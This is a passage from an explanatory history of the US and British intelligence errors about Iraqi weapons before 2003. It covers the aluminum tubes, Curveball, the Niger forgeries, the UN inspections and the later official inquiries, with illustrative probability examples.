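The analysts had good reasons for suspicion. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden much of its nuclear program before and after the 1991 war, and had never fully accounted for the stocks it later admitted to. The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to start from the hypothesis that Iraq was still hiding something, but found that this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption" over time.

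The change is easiest to follow in the nuclear assessments. In October 1997 the agencies' joint committee on nuclear intelligence had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its program. It thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but could not tell whether Iraq had begun. In 1998 some informants described "low-level theoretical research," while others said that all nuclear work had stopped. A year later the committee still had no specific evidence, though it noted that Iraq had more opportunity with the inspectors gone. In December 2000 the agencies still saw no major steps toward rebuilding the program.

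By October 2002, however, most agencies dated the start of the rebuilding to about December 1998, although they had found no firm evidence of it when they watched Iraq in 1999 and 2000. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) calls the agencies' timing "unclear and confusing." A senior intelligence official had told the committee that Iraq began "efforts" in 1999, but that the five to seven years it was estimated to need to build a nuclear weapon began only in 2002.

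Fear of another surprise like that of 1991 also led the analysts to treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. But Iraq's obstruction had other possible explanations. Tracey argues in *Trapped by a Mindset* that analysts pursued only one hypothesis, and he lists four others they could have compared with it. One was that Iraq had neither banned weapons nor active programs. Saddam would have had a reason to obstruct inspectors even then, because he wanted Iran and his opponents at home to suspect that he still had such weapons. An Iraqi general later called this policy "deterrence by doubt." Tracey doubts that even a careful comparison would have led analysts to conclude that Iraq had nothing, but it would probably have made them less certain.

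### The October 2002 estimate

In September 2002, while Congress debated military action, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report, the agencies had never devoted one to Iraq's banned weapons. To save time, officials assembled the new estimate largely from existing papers. The agencies' analysts met on September 25 to settle the draft, and the agencies issued *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) about a week later.

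The table compares its main claims with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), the US-led team that searched Iraq for prohibited weapons after the 2003 invasion.

| Weapons | What the agencies claimed | Main basis | What the ISG found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its program and would probably have a bomb by 2007 to 2009 | Aluminum tubes | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
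| Biological | Iraq had such weapons and could make more in mobile plants | One informant, code-named Curveball | No evidence of stocks or mobile plants |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons | Uncertain satellite images, thin reports and gaps in Iraq's accounts | No substantial stocks and no credible sign of renewed production |

The agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile but gave a tonnage anyway. They expressed high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but only moderate confidence about when it would have a nuclear bomb. They were also highly confident that "we are not detecting portions of these weapons programs." They could not have had direct evidence of undetected activity, so this confidence must have come from Iraq's past behavior. That behavior was already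 their reason for suspecting Iraq, so they were in effect counting it twice.

The agencies also now wrote that Iraq "has" biological weapons, after writing in earlier assessments that it could have them. A CIA analyst who worked on the subject later told the Senate committee that the sentence should have included the words "we assess."

### The aluminum tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas at very high speed inside a tube called a rotor. The heavier atoms drift toward the wall, and the lighter ones, which a bomb needs, collect nearer the middle. A single machine separates very little, so an enrichment plant links thousands of them.

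In early 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminum alloy. UN resolutions forbade Iraq to import such tubes because they could have nuclear uses. Iraq was therefore breaking a rule whatever it wanted them for, but the agencies were arguing over the much graver charge that it wanted them to help make a nuclear bomb.

On April 10, 2001, the CIA wrote that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program." The Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear experts, disagreed the next day. Its analysts thought Iraq more likely wanted the tubes for conventional weapons, such as rockets, though they admitted they knew of no Iraqi weapon that matched the tubes exactly. By May 9 they had found one, an 81 mm artillery rocket that Iraq built at its Nasser factory from tubes of the same kind. Iraq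 had 160,000 of these tubes in 1989 and still had more than 66,000 in 1996, when it declared them to IAEA inspectors.

| Tube | Outer diameter | Wall thickness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq tried to buy in 2001 | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm |
| Nasser 81 rocket, declared in 1996 | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm |
| Zippe centrifuge, closest version | 76.2 mm | 1 mm | 332 mm |
| Beams centrifuge | 76.2 mm | 3.2 mm | about 900 mm |
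| Iraq's first centrifuge | 96 mm | 6 mm | 651 mm |

The rocket tubes, unlike any of these centrifuges, also used the same alloy. But in July 2001 the CIA wrote that the dimensions of the new tubes "match" a design by the centrifuge pioneer Gernot Zippe. Energy Department analysts asked Zippe, who confirmed that his rotors had walls no more than 1 mm thick. The CIA's comparison chart, which the agencies reprinted in the NIE, listed those walls as 2.8 mm thick and left out the Nasser rocket.

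The CIA argued, reasonably, that Iraq's engineers would build what they could, even if it was far from the best design. The only centrifuges they had built without much foreign help were of the Beams design, with thick aluminum rotors, and before 1991 they had enriched uranium with outdated calutrons. The Energy Department replied that Iraq had since obtained drawings and parts for a much better machine from German engineers. Nobody had ever made the Beams design work beyond a pilot plant.

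The tubes resembled the Beams centrifuge design in length and wall thickness, and the Zippe design in inner diameter. When Energy Department analysts asked which design Iraq would use, a CIA analyst answered that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that he could not speculate. If analysts can match different measurements to different designs, they can make many tubes appear suitable for a centrifuge.

The National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's center of expertise on conventional weapons, bolstered the CIA's confidence by judging it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. The center's Iraq analyst had read none of the department's papers and knew the department's position only from the CIA and the DIA, which both opposed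 it. The center later conceded that light rockets typically use the alloy used in the tubes.

### Spin tests, price and missing parts

Before the NIE came out, a CIA contractor spun one of the tubes at 60,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The agencies cited this as a rough sign that the tube could serve as a rotor. In a working centrifuge, a tube of this diameter would have to spin at about 90,000 rpm. The stress on a spinning tube rises with the square of its speed, so the test put less than half the stress of normal use on the tube.

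In January 2003 the CIA reported that a tube had spun at 90,000 rpm for two hours. The report described five tests, four of which had failed or ended early. A corrected version that May, after the invasion, listed 31 tests. Only one sample had reached 90,000 rpm without visible damage, and it had run for 65 minutes. Three others reached between 95,000 and 100,100 rpm, but vibration deformed them.

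The Energy Department's experts pointed out that a rotor must run day and night for years. To be safe at 90,000 revolutions per minute, it should survive a speed about 20% higher, or 108,000. One of them compared the test to briefly running a car's engine at 6,500 revolutions per minute, which does not prove that the car could cross the country that way. The CIA had not consulted the department about the tests. The CIA's centrifuge analyst told the Senate committee, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove."

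Even a flawless result would have revealed almost nothing about the tubes' purpose. All the agencies already agreed, from basic engineering calculations, that a well-made tube of this alloy could spin fast enough, and a tube Iraq had ordered for a rocket would have done equally well.

The agencies also wrote that Iraq's willingness to pay a high price, up to $17.50 per tube, suggested a project of national importance. Most reports put the price at $15 to $16, and some as low as $10. An American manufacturer quoted an Energy Department analyst $19.27 for similar tubes, without Iraq's demands for precision, which could have raised the price. American rocket engineers told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that this alloy was the usual choice for cheap rockets worldwide.

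Iraq's demand for precision was harder to explain. The committee accepted that Iraq had asked for tighter tolerances (smaller permitted errors in size) than rocket makers usually require. But these tolerances were looser than those Iraq had used for its earlier centrifuges. Iraq would also have had to machine the tubes down to make rotors, so it would have had no reason to pay for exact dimensions. The rocket engineers said that inexperienced designers tend to ask for more precision than they need.

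Centrifuges made from these tubes would have been very inefficient. One Energy Department analyst's first reaction was that if Iraq really planned to build them, "we should just give them the tubes." The department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that Iraq's best centrifuge from before 1991 had four to five times the capacity of one made from the tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, and only Russia and the European consortium Urenco were known to have operated more than 10,000 centrifuges.

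Inefficiency alone could not rule out a centrifuge program, since Iraq had used poor methods before. The lack of related purchases was stronger evidence against one. For 32,000 rotors, Iraq would also have needed 64,000 end caps and 64,000 bearings, and the Senate committee received no intelligence that Iraq had tried to buy them. Rockets would not have required these parts, but a centrifuge program on that scale would probably have left some trace of orders for them.

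The agencies cited both Iraq's secrecy and its lack of caution in buying the tubes as evidence that they were for centrifuges. They noted that Iraq used middlemen to hide who was buying the tubes, as it had for nuclear equipment before 1991, and that its agents had approached many suppliers, departing from Iraq's "traditionally cautious approach." But Iraq needed middlemen to import banned tubes for any purpose, and it used them even for everyday goods it could have bought legally. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the agents' carelessness was evidence against a secret nuclear program.

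### How "could be" became "is"

All the agencies agreed that Iraq could make centrifuge rotors from the tubes if it modified them. When the CIA told policymakers about the dispute, it stressed this agreement. According to the WMD Commission, the agreement led many CIA and DIA analysts to treat the tubes as evidence that Iraq was making rotors. A CIA paper from September 2002 was titled *Iraq's Hunt for Aluminum Tubes: Evidence of a Renewed Uranium Enrichment Program*.

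The public heard even less about the uncertainty. Pfiffner writes in *Intelligence and Decision Making before the War with Iraq* that the administration leaked the story of the tubes to the *New York Times* early that September, and that Vice President Dick Cheney and national security adviser Condoleezza Rice quickly confirmed it in interviews. Albright (2003) recalled in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*, written after the invasion, that President Bush and other senior officials had widely described the tubes as key centrifuge parts.

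Repetition made the case look stronger than it was. Between July 2001 and July 2002, the CIA produced at least nine more assessments that discussed the tubes, without adding any support for its view. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not challenge them. CIA director George Tenet testified that he had not known about the dispute until mid-September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began.

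The agency also passed up chances to check its conclusion. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, which used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications. According to the commission, the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. But the CIA's centrifuge analyst told the Senate committee that he had twice asked a foreign government for information about the rocket and received none. Both accounts could be true, but neither the CIA nor the DIA obtained the specifications until well after the invasion began.

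On September 16, 2002, the CIA gave its file on the tubes to a team of outside contractors. The contractors consulted no other agency, relied on the Army center's mistaken analysis of rockets, and endorsed the centrifuge explanation the next day.

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. The Army center called this "a poorly disguised cover story," and the CIA told senior officials much the same. A cover story was possible, since a careful smuggler might choose rotors that looked like rocket parts, but Iraq had declared its rocket tubes five years before the disputed order. After the war, Ja'far Diya Ja'far, who had led Iraq's enrichment program before 1991, told American interrogators that rockets would have been a poor cover because Iraq had difficulty importing anything.

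The odds rule shows how much suspecting a cover story can change a conclusion. In an example with invented figures, an analyst is 80% sure that the tubes are for centrifuges, which is odds of 4 to 1. The chance of an exact match with Iraq's rocket is 90% if the tubes are for rockets and perhaps 5% if they are for centrifuges. An exact match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5/90, or 1/18, which lowers the odds to 4 to 18, a probability of about 18%. If the analyst then decides that Iraq is deceitful enough to disguise rotors as rocket tubes much of the time, and raises the 5% to 45%, the ratio becomes 1/2 and the probability falls only to 67%. Suspecting deceit can make the match much weaker evidence for rockets, but the match would be evidence for centrifuges only if disguised rotors matched the rocket more often than real rocket tubes do.

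Some analysts even counted Iraq's denials as support for the centrifuge theory. The commission concluded that they had shifted the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have banned weapons. Iraq could hardly provide it, because the analysts took evidence of innocence as a sign of deception and a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

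The biological case depended mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer living abroad, whom American officials called Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed his statements to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. He described seven mobile plants for making biological weapons and said that one had begun production as early as 1997.

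Some independent evidence supported his story. UN inspectors had found Iraqi notes from the mid-1990s about mobile fermentation, and moving the work onto trucks would have been a sensible way to evade inspections. Satellite images also showed buildings where he said they were, but a skeptical CIA officer pointed out that this proved only that he had been to the sites, not that he knew of any weapons work there. American contractors replicated the design he described and found that it worked, but this showed only what Iraq could have built.

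The images also showed a wall across the path that his trailers supposedly used. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone studying satellite images. They gave a similar explanation for why UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, had not found any mobile plants. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden."

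Almost nobody checked who Curveball was. The foreign intelligence service handling him would not let Americans question him and told them that he spoke no English. The DIA's human-intelligence branch considered itself a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts could judge whether the plants he described were technically plausible, but not whether he had worked on one. Only one American official is known to have met him before the war. At their meeting in May 2000, the official found that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

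In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what Curveball said, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. That autumn a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the service handling Curveball. By the chief's account, the representative said Curveball had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be inventing things. The chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal," because he assumed the case for mobile plants had plenty of other sources.

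On December 19, 2002, CIA officers met to decide how far to trust Curveball. The head of one group argued that nobody had vetted him and that he had become less helpful once he gained the right to stay in his new country. The agency's biological weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and seems to have won the argument. Witnesses disagree about who else heard the doubts. John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, said nobody had told him that Curveball might be a fabricator.

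In the NIE, the agencies attributed their claims about the mobile plants to multiple sources. These were Curveball and three others, each of whom had provided a single report on the subject. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another withdrew his story in October 2003. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that, without Curveball, analysts could honestly have said only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile program and was seeking parts that would support one.

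To someone who reads them month after month, a hundred reports from one man feel like more than one source. The commission noticed the same effect in the short articles that the president received each morning. Articles in a steady series on one topic seemed to confirm one another, even when they all relied on the same person.

Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's claims to the UN Security Council in February 2003. After the invasion, troops found two trailers, and Curveball said some of their parts resembled those of the plants he had described. The ISG concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for producing hydrogen. The CIA formally judged Curveball's reports fabricated and recalled them in May 2004.

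### The Niger papers

The claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa also rested largely on one source that several reports repeated. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a deal between Iraq and Niger. According to one, Niger had agreed in July 2000 to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of natural uranium.

In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to ask officials he knew in Niger whether the country had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract. But he recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations," which he had taken to mean uranium, and said he had let the matter drop. His account was evidence against a sale, but it left open whether Iraq had tried to buy uranium.

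On October 9, 2002, a few days after the agencies finished the NIE, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that supposedly documented the uranium deal. State Department analysts soon warned that the papers might be fakes. The CIA did not obtain copies for its weapons analysts until months later. Meanwhile, it kept telling policymakers about Iraq's search for African uranium without mentioning the doubts. In his State of the Union address on January 28, 2003, President Bush cited a British finding that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

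When the IAEA received the papers, it immediately recognized them as forgeries. The forgers had misspelled words, used wrong titles for officials and cited an outdated law. They also dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000," which was a Friday. The foreign service's three original reports were based on the same forgeries, so the papers from Rome did not independently confirm them. The CIA then realized this and recalled all three reports in April 2003.

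The agencies had written in the NIE that Iraq was "vigorously" trying to acquire uranium. The Senate committee found some other intelligence that Iraq may have been trying to acquire it, but not vigorously. The ISG later found evidence of only one offer of uranium to Iraq after 1991. A Ugandan businessman offered uranium, reportedly from the Congo, to Iraq's embassy in Nairobi, and the embassy told him that Iraq did not deal in such materials because of the sanctions.

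### Where the dissents appeared

Members of Congress who read the whole secret estimate could find serious objections in it. In a statement at the end of the key judgments, the State Department's intelligence bureau said Iraq was making at least a limited effort to maintain and acquire nuclear-related capabilities, but that there was no "compelling case" that it had a comprehensive weapons program. The bureau called the African uranium claims "highly dubious" much further back, in an annex on page 84. The Energy Department's dissent on the tubes appeared in parentheses in the key judgments and at length in the body. The Air Force's intelligence director objected to the claim that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents, because the newest one was so small that its main purpose was probably reconnaissance. No agency significantly dissented from the section on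 biological weapons.

The Energy Department weakened its own dissent by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Since it rejected the tubes as evidence, it had to rely on much weaker signs, such as the African uranium reports and Iraq's attempts to buy magnets, which were probably for missiles. The agencies also cited a speech as evidence that Iraq was reviving its nuclear establishment. In it, Saddam supposedly told his atomic energy commission that its responsibilities had doubled, but he was praising engineers for their work on medicines. The department's analyst later admitted that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding, though the analyst denied that there had been political pressure.

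The public version of the estimate expressed more certainty than the secret one. The agencies began the secret estimate with "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs." *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), which the CIA published that October, begins with "Iraq has continued." The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks "We judge that" among the omissions. Pfiffner found that the public paper contained the most disturbing claims but few of the reservations.

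The White House did not release excerpts from the secret estimate, including the main dissents, until July 2003, four months after the war began. When the National Security Archive (2004) requested the rest, the CIA sent 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text. All of that text was already public, apart from the title pages and a list of names.

### What the search revealed about the tubes

The ISG concluded that Iraq's efforts to make 81 mm rockets best explained the tubes. It found no evidence of a design for an 81 mm rotor, and Iraqi nuclear scientists thought such a rotor impractical at best. It also found plausible reasons for the tubes' unusually precise specifications. The rockets had been landing too far apart, and some Iraqis hoped more uniform tubes would improve their accuracy. After years of improvised changes to the rocket, a military committee had also set stricter specifications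 to return it to the original Italian design. Earlier tubes had corroded in storage, so Iraq now wanted a protective coating and careful packing.

Some facts fit the rocket explanation less well. Iraq had often made rockets from tubes that fell short of the new standards. In the last months before the war, it accepted lower-quality tubes from its own factories while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. It had also considered steel, but rejected it because the rocket would have needed major design changes. It was unclear why Iraq kept taking the risk of buying banned tubes if cruder ones were good enough.

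The ISG attributed the tight specifications to bureaucracy and fear. The head of Iraq's military industries, Dr. Huwaysh, managed rigidly and demanded quick results. His engineers had no time to study why the rockets scattered, so they tightened the specifications and hoped that would help. Some did so partly to appear effective. Iraq had started making the tubes itself only in 2002, and production was expensive, which gave it another reason to keep trying to buy them abroad. This explanation is believable, but it relies partly on what Iraqi officials said after their defeat, when they had strong reasons to deny a nuclear program. The match with the rocket tubes declared in 1996 does not depend on those statements.

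Someone had also asked a possible supplier for tubes 84 mm in diameter, which would not have fitted the rocket but would have made slightly better centrifuges. The ISG found no clear sign that the request came from Iraq. It also learned that Iraq already owned 500 tons of aluminum shafts 120 mm in diameter, imported before the sanctions of 1990. These were a better size for centrifuges, but Iraq was using them in its rocket program in the months before the invasion.

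By March 2005 the CIA's analysts agreed that the tubes had most likely been for rockets. The agency had still not published a reassessment.

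## The inspections in Iraq and the inquiries into the error, 2002 to 2017

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on November 27, 2002, eight weeks after the American agencies issued their estimate. Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted earlier that month, had given Iraq a last chance to disarm and entitled inspectors to enter any site and question anyone in private. IAEA inspectors looked for a nuclear program. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The UN withdrew the inspectors after sixteen weeks, on March 18, 2003, and the war began the next day.

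### What the inspectors found

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the IAEA carried out 237 inspections at 148 sites, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The teams came without notice, and UNMOVIC (2003) told the Security Council that it had seen no convincing evidence that Iraqi officials knew in advance where inspectors were going. In the early inspections of 1991, inspectors had often given 24 hours' warning, which was enough time to empty a building, so finding a building empty was weaker evidence of innocence in 1991 than in 2003.

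The inspectors found violations. A panel of experts calculated that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the Council allowed. Iraq disagreed, but it began destroying the missiles on March 1. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Council that "we are not watching the breaking of toothpicks." By his later count, when the inspectors left, Iraq had destroyed 50 of the 75 missiles it had declared as deployed; Arms Control Today put the total at 72. UNMOVIC also found 231 illegal missile engines, 14 empty rocket warheads that could have carried chemical weapons, and at most a liter of an ingredient for mustard gas. It found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no sign that Iraq was still making them.

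Intelligence agencies had told UNMOVIC that Iraq had weapons laboratories on trucks and underground. Its inspectors found mobile food-testing laboratories and large containers of seed-processing equipment. They used ground-penetrating radar at several places and found no hidden factories. Blix said he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors.

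The nuclear findings were clearer. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, presented them to the Council on March 7 in a statement titled *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. To assess the aluminum tubes, his inspectors used Iraq's design documents, purchasing records and committee minutes, and questioned the people involved. They learned that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The first copies worked badly, and over the years several committees took up the project and each changed the specifications. The inspectors concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

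The minutes were much better evidence of what the tubes were for than spin tests, because a centrifuge program would not normally produce years of minutes about inaccurate rockets. Iraq could have forged the minutes, but it would have had to make them agree with the purchasing records, the samples and the engineers' separate accounts.

ElBaradei's staff compared the layout, contents and signatures of the Niger papers with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. They concluded that the papers were "not authentic," and outside experts agreed. Iraq suggested that the story had come from an innocent visit one of its officials made to Niger and other African countries in February 1999.

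The inspectors also visited buildings that Iraq had put up or rebuilt since 1998, according to satellite images, and found no nuclear work in any of them. Most of the industry they saw had decayed badly since the 1980s because foreign suppliers and skilled workers had left. ElBaradei told the Council that after three months of inspections his agency had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear weapons program.

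### How much an empty search was worth

The inspectors' failure to find anything weakened some of the American charges more than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst starts out 90% sure that Iraq is enriching uranium and 90% sure that it is hiding chemical shells. An enrichment plant needs large buildings, a lot of electricity and many specialists, so the inspectors might have a 20% chance of missing one. A few truckloads of shells are much easier to miss, so the chance might be 70%. If Iraq has no plant and no shells, the inspectors will certainly find nothing.

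| Charge | Odds before the inspections | Chance of missing it | Odds afterward | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium | 9 to 1 | 20% | 1.8 to 1 | about 64% |
| Hiding chemical shells | 9 to 1 | 70% | 6.3 to 1 | about 86% |

Given these figures, an analyst could reasonably have kept believing that the shells existed but should have become far less sure about the uranium. Similarly, ElBaradei came close to clearing Iraq of the nuclear charge, while Blix said that banned items might still exist and that he needed more time.

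American and British intelligence officials did not revise their estimates in either case. Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service who reviewed his country's intelligence in 2004, was surprised that nobody had re-evaluated it in early 2003 as the inspectors kept finding nothing. The political scientist Robert Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, called the same failure a puzzle. He had studied the American agencies and concluded that by the end of 2002 their officers knew war was coming whatever they said and had largely stopped doing serious, unbiased work. He conjectured that the same might be true of the British.

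### Why the results did not stop the war

Resolution 1441 required Iraq to cooperate "immediately, unconditionally and actively," so Iraq could violate it even if it had no banned weapons left. On January 27, according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003), Blix said Iraq had let his teams into every site they had asked to see, with only one delay, but had done too little to settle the old questions about its weapons. By March 7 he saw real progress, but said that steps taken three or four months after the resolution could hardly count as "immediate." He wanted inspections to continue for months, "not years, nor weeks."

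The United States would not wait that long. According to Jervis, Washington decided to go to war and set the date based on military needs, the approaching hot weather and the difficulty of keeping up political support. President Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, believed that Saddam would never really change. Anyone who believed that would see his cooperation in 2003 as another trick and expect further cooperation to prove nothing. Jervis knew of no evidence that either leader cut the inspections short out of fear that they would clear Saddam.

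Some of Iraq's efforts to comply were taken as evidence against it. In his February 2003 speech to the Council, Colin Powell cited an intercepted conversation in which one Republican Guard commander told another to "remove" the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up, and he presented this as concealment. A Pentagon study later concluded that he and the intelligence agencies had misread it, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*. That winter the Iraqi government had ordered units to check that they had no equipment or evidence left from the old weapons, and warned commanders that they would be held responsible for anything the inspectors found. Officers under such an order would have removed references to nerve agents whether or not Iraq still had any, so the conversation was very weak evidence that it did.

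Historians still disagree about whether better evidence could have prevented the invasion. In *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), Joseph Stieb divides them into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly feared that Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists would endanger the United States, and the other that the administration mainly wanted to preserve and extend American power. A clear finding that Iraq was unarmed might have mattered a great deal if the first school is right, but if the second is, it would probably have changed the public argument more than the decision.

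### Why Iraq could not prove its innocence

Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence that might have cleared it. In *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of its 2004 report, the Iraq Survey Group traced the problem to July 1991. Iraq had declared some of its weapons to the UN and hidden others. When the inspections proved more thorough than Saddam expected, he ordered his son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who ran the weapons programs, to destroy large numbers of the hidden weapons in secret, and the Iraqis failed to document what they had destroyed. Amir al-Sa'adi, an adviser to Saddam, later said this decision had harmed Iraq as much as the invasion of Kuwait.

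Twelve years later, the Iraqis tried to make up for the missing records by digging at the site where they said they had buried 157 destroyed R-400 bombs, a type built to carry germs. Excavations in 2003 accounted for 104, and inspectors had dug up another 24 in the 1990s. The liquid in two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax. This supported most of Iraq's story, but Blix pointed out that counting the buried bombs does not show how many the factory made.

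The same difficulty affected every stockpile. Inspectors calculated what was missing by subtracting what Iraq had used or destroyed from what it had produced, so a mistake in any of these figures could lead them to count weapons that had never existed. If a factory's records overstated its output by 50 tons, for example, the missing total would be 50 tons too high. Iraq also offered to measure the anthrax it had poured onto the ground in 1991, but Blix thought the results would still be open to interpretation.

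Witnesses could have helped, and Iraq gave the inspectors lists of people who had taken part in the destruction, but only 14 of the 54 private interviews UNMOVIC requested took place. Even private interviews in Iraq had limited value, because Iraqi officials had threatened weapons scientists with death if they kept banned documents. A scientist under that threat would deny knowing of any weapons whether or not they existed.

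In June, at the UN Security Council's *4768th meeting* (2003), Blix gave what was probably his last briefing to the Council. He said it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion that something exists" merely because it was unaccounted for. He also said Iraq had been responsible for producing the missing items or convincing evidence that they were gone. These statements are consistent, because missing records justified keeping inspectors in Iraq even though they were weak evidence that the weapons were there.

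### Saddam's reasons for obstruction

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a dilemma that Iraq's leaders had created for themselves. Continued denial would keep UN sanctions in place, but revealing more would prove that they had been lying and would probably keep the sanctions in place too. When Husayn Kamil fled to Jordan in August 1995, officials who feared what he would say planted hidden weapons documents on his chicken farm and then presented them to the inspectors as a gesture of goodwill. The handover confirmed that Iraq had been hiding documents for years. The inspectors searched harder, and the Iraqis came to associate cooperation with more scrutiny and longer sanctions.

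Saddam also feared that the inspectors would reveal how weak Iraq was. He regarded Iran as his main enemy and believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, he thought the UN's uncertainty about his weapons made Iran more cautious. The evidence for this motive comes largely from captured officials, who had reasons to slant their answers. One of them, Ali Hasan al-Majid, said that Saddam wanted to avoid looking weak but had never discussed deception as a policy.

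Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety may explain much of the obstruction in the 1990s at least as well. Before inspectors visited a site, his security officers hid papers about his family, prisoners and human rights abuses. In late 1998 he refused to let inspectors into a Ba'ath Party headquarters because he thought they could reveal his location to American bombers. Iraq was also hiding illegal purchases of conventional weapons from Russia, Belarus and the former Yugoslavia. In 2002 it moved military equipment around the country to protect it from cruise missiles, and Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz said that nobody had expected this to look suspicious.

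Each of these motives would have led an unarmed Iraq to behave much like an armed one. The obstruction was therefore a much weaker sign of hidden weapons than the analysts had assumed, though it still justified suspicion.

Saddam had partly stopped bluffing before the war. In December 2002 he told his generals that Iraq had no banned weapons, which surprised them and badly hurt morale. He also ordered full cooperation with the inspectors, expecting the UN to report it and the sanctions to end. But in March 2003 he hinted to ministers and officers that he had some secret weapon after all, by which he probably meant an insurgency.

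Even senior Iraqis were unsure what to believe. Saddam had asked his ministers that autumn what the inspectors could discover "when we have nothing." But Huwaysh, who ran the military industries and should have known better than the Americans what Iraq had, began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something even from him. He took the Americans' confidence as evidence, because he could not understand why Bush would make such open threats without irrefutable information.

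The accusers were closer to the truth about Saddam's ambitions. The ISG concluded that he wanted to rebuild his weapons programs once the sanctions ended, though it found no written plan and relied heavily on what his aides had heard him say or guessed he meant. This finding is a good argument for continued monitoring, but it does not make the 2002 charge true, because that charge was that Iraq already had weapons and programs.

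### What each inquiry could examine

The official inquiries into the error had different mandates. The Senate intelligence committee published several reports between 2004 and 2008, two of which appear in the table. A British inquiry under John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, took seven years.

| Inquiry | What it examined | What it concluded about political influence |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, 2004 | The American agencies' prewar work | No evidence that officials pressured analysts to change their judgments about the weapons |
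| Butler review, 2004 | British intelligence and the government's use of it | No deliberate distortion, but a public dossier that omitted important warnings about the evidence |
| WMD Commission, 2005 | The American agencies, but not how policymakers used their work | No analyst altered a judgment because of pressure |
| Senate committee, 2008 | American leaders' public statements | Intelligence generally supported their claims about weapons, but they left out disagreements and uncertainty |
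| Chilcot inquiry, 2016 | The British decision for war and its aftermath | Blair's government presented the threat with unjustified certainty, but his office did not improperly influence the dossier |

A government can exaggerate intelligence without influencing the analysts who write it. The Senate report on public statements and much of the Chilcot inquiry are about exaggeration, so they do not contradict the WMD Commission, which looked only at the analysts. The dispute is about why the analysts were wrong.

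### Poor analysis

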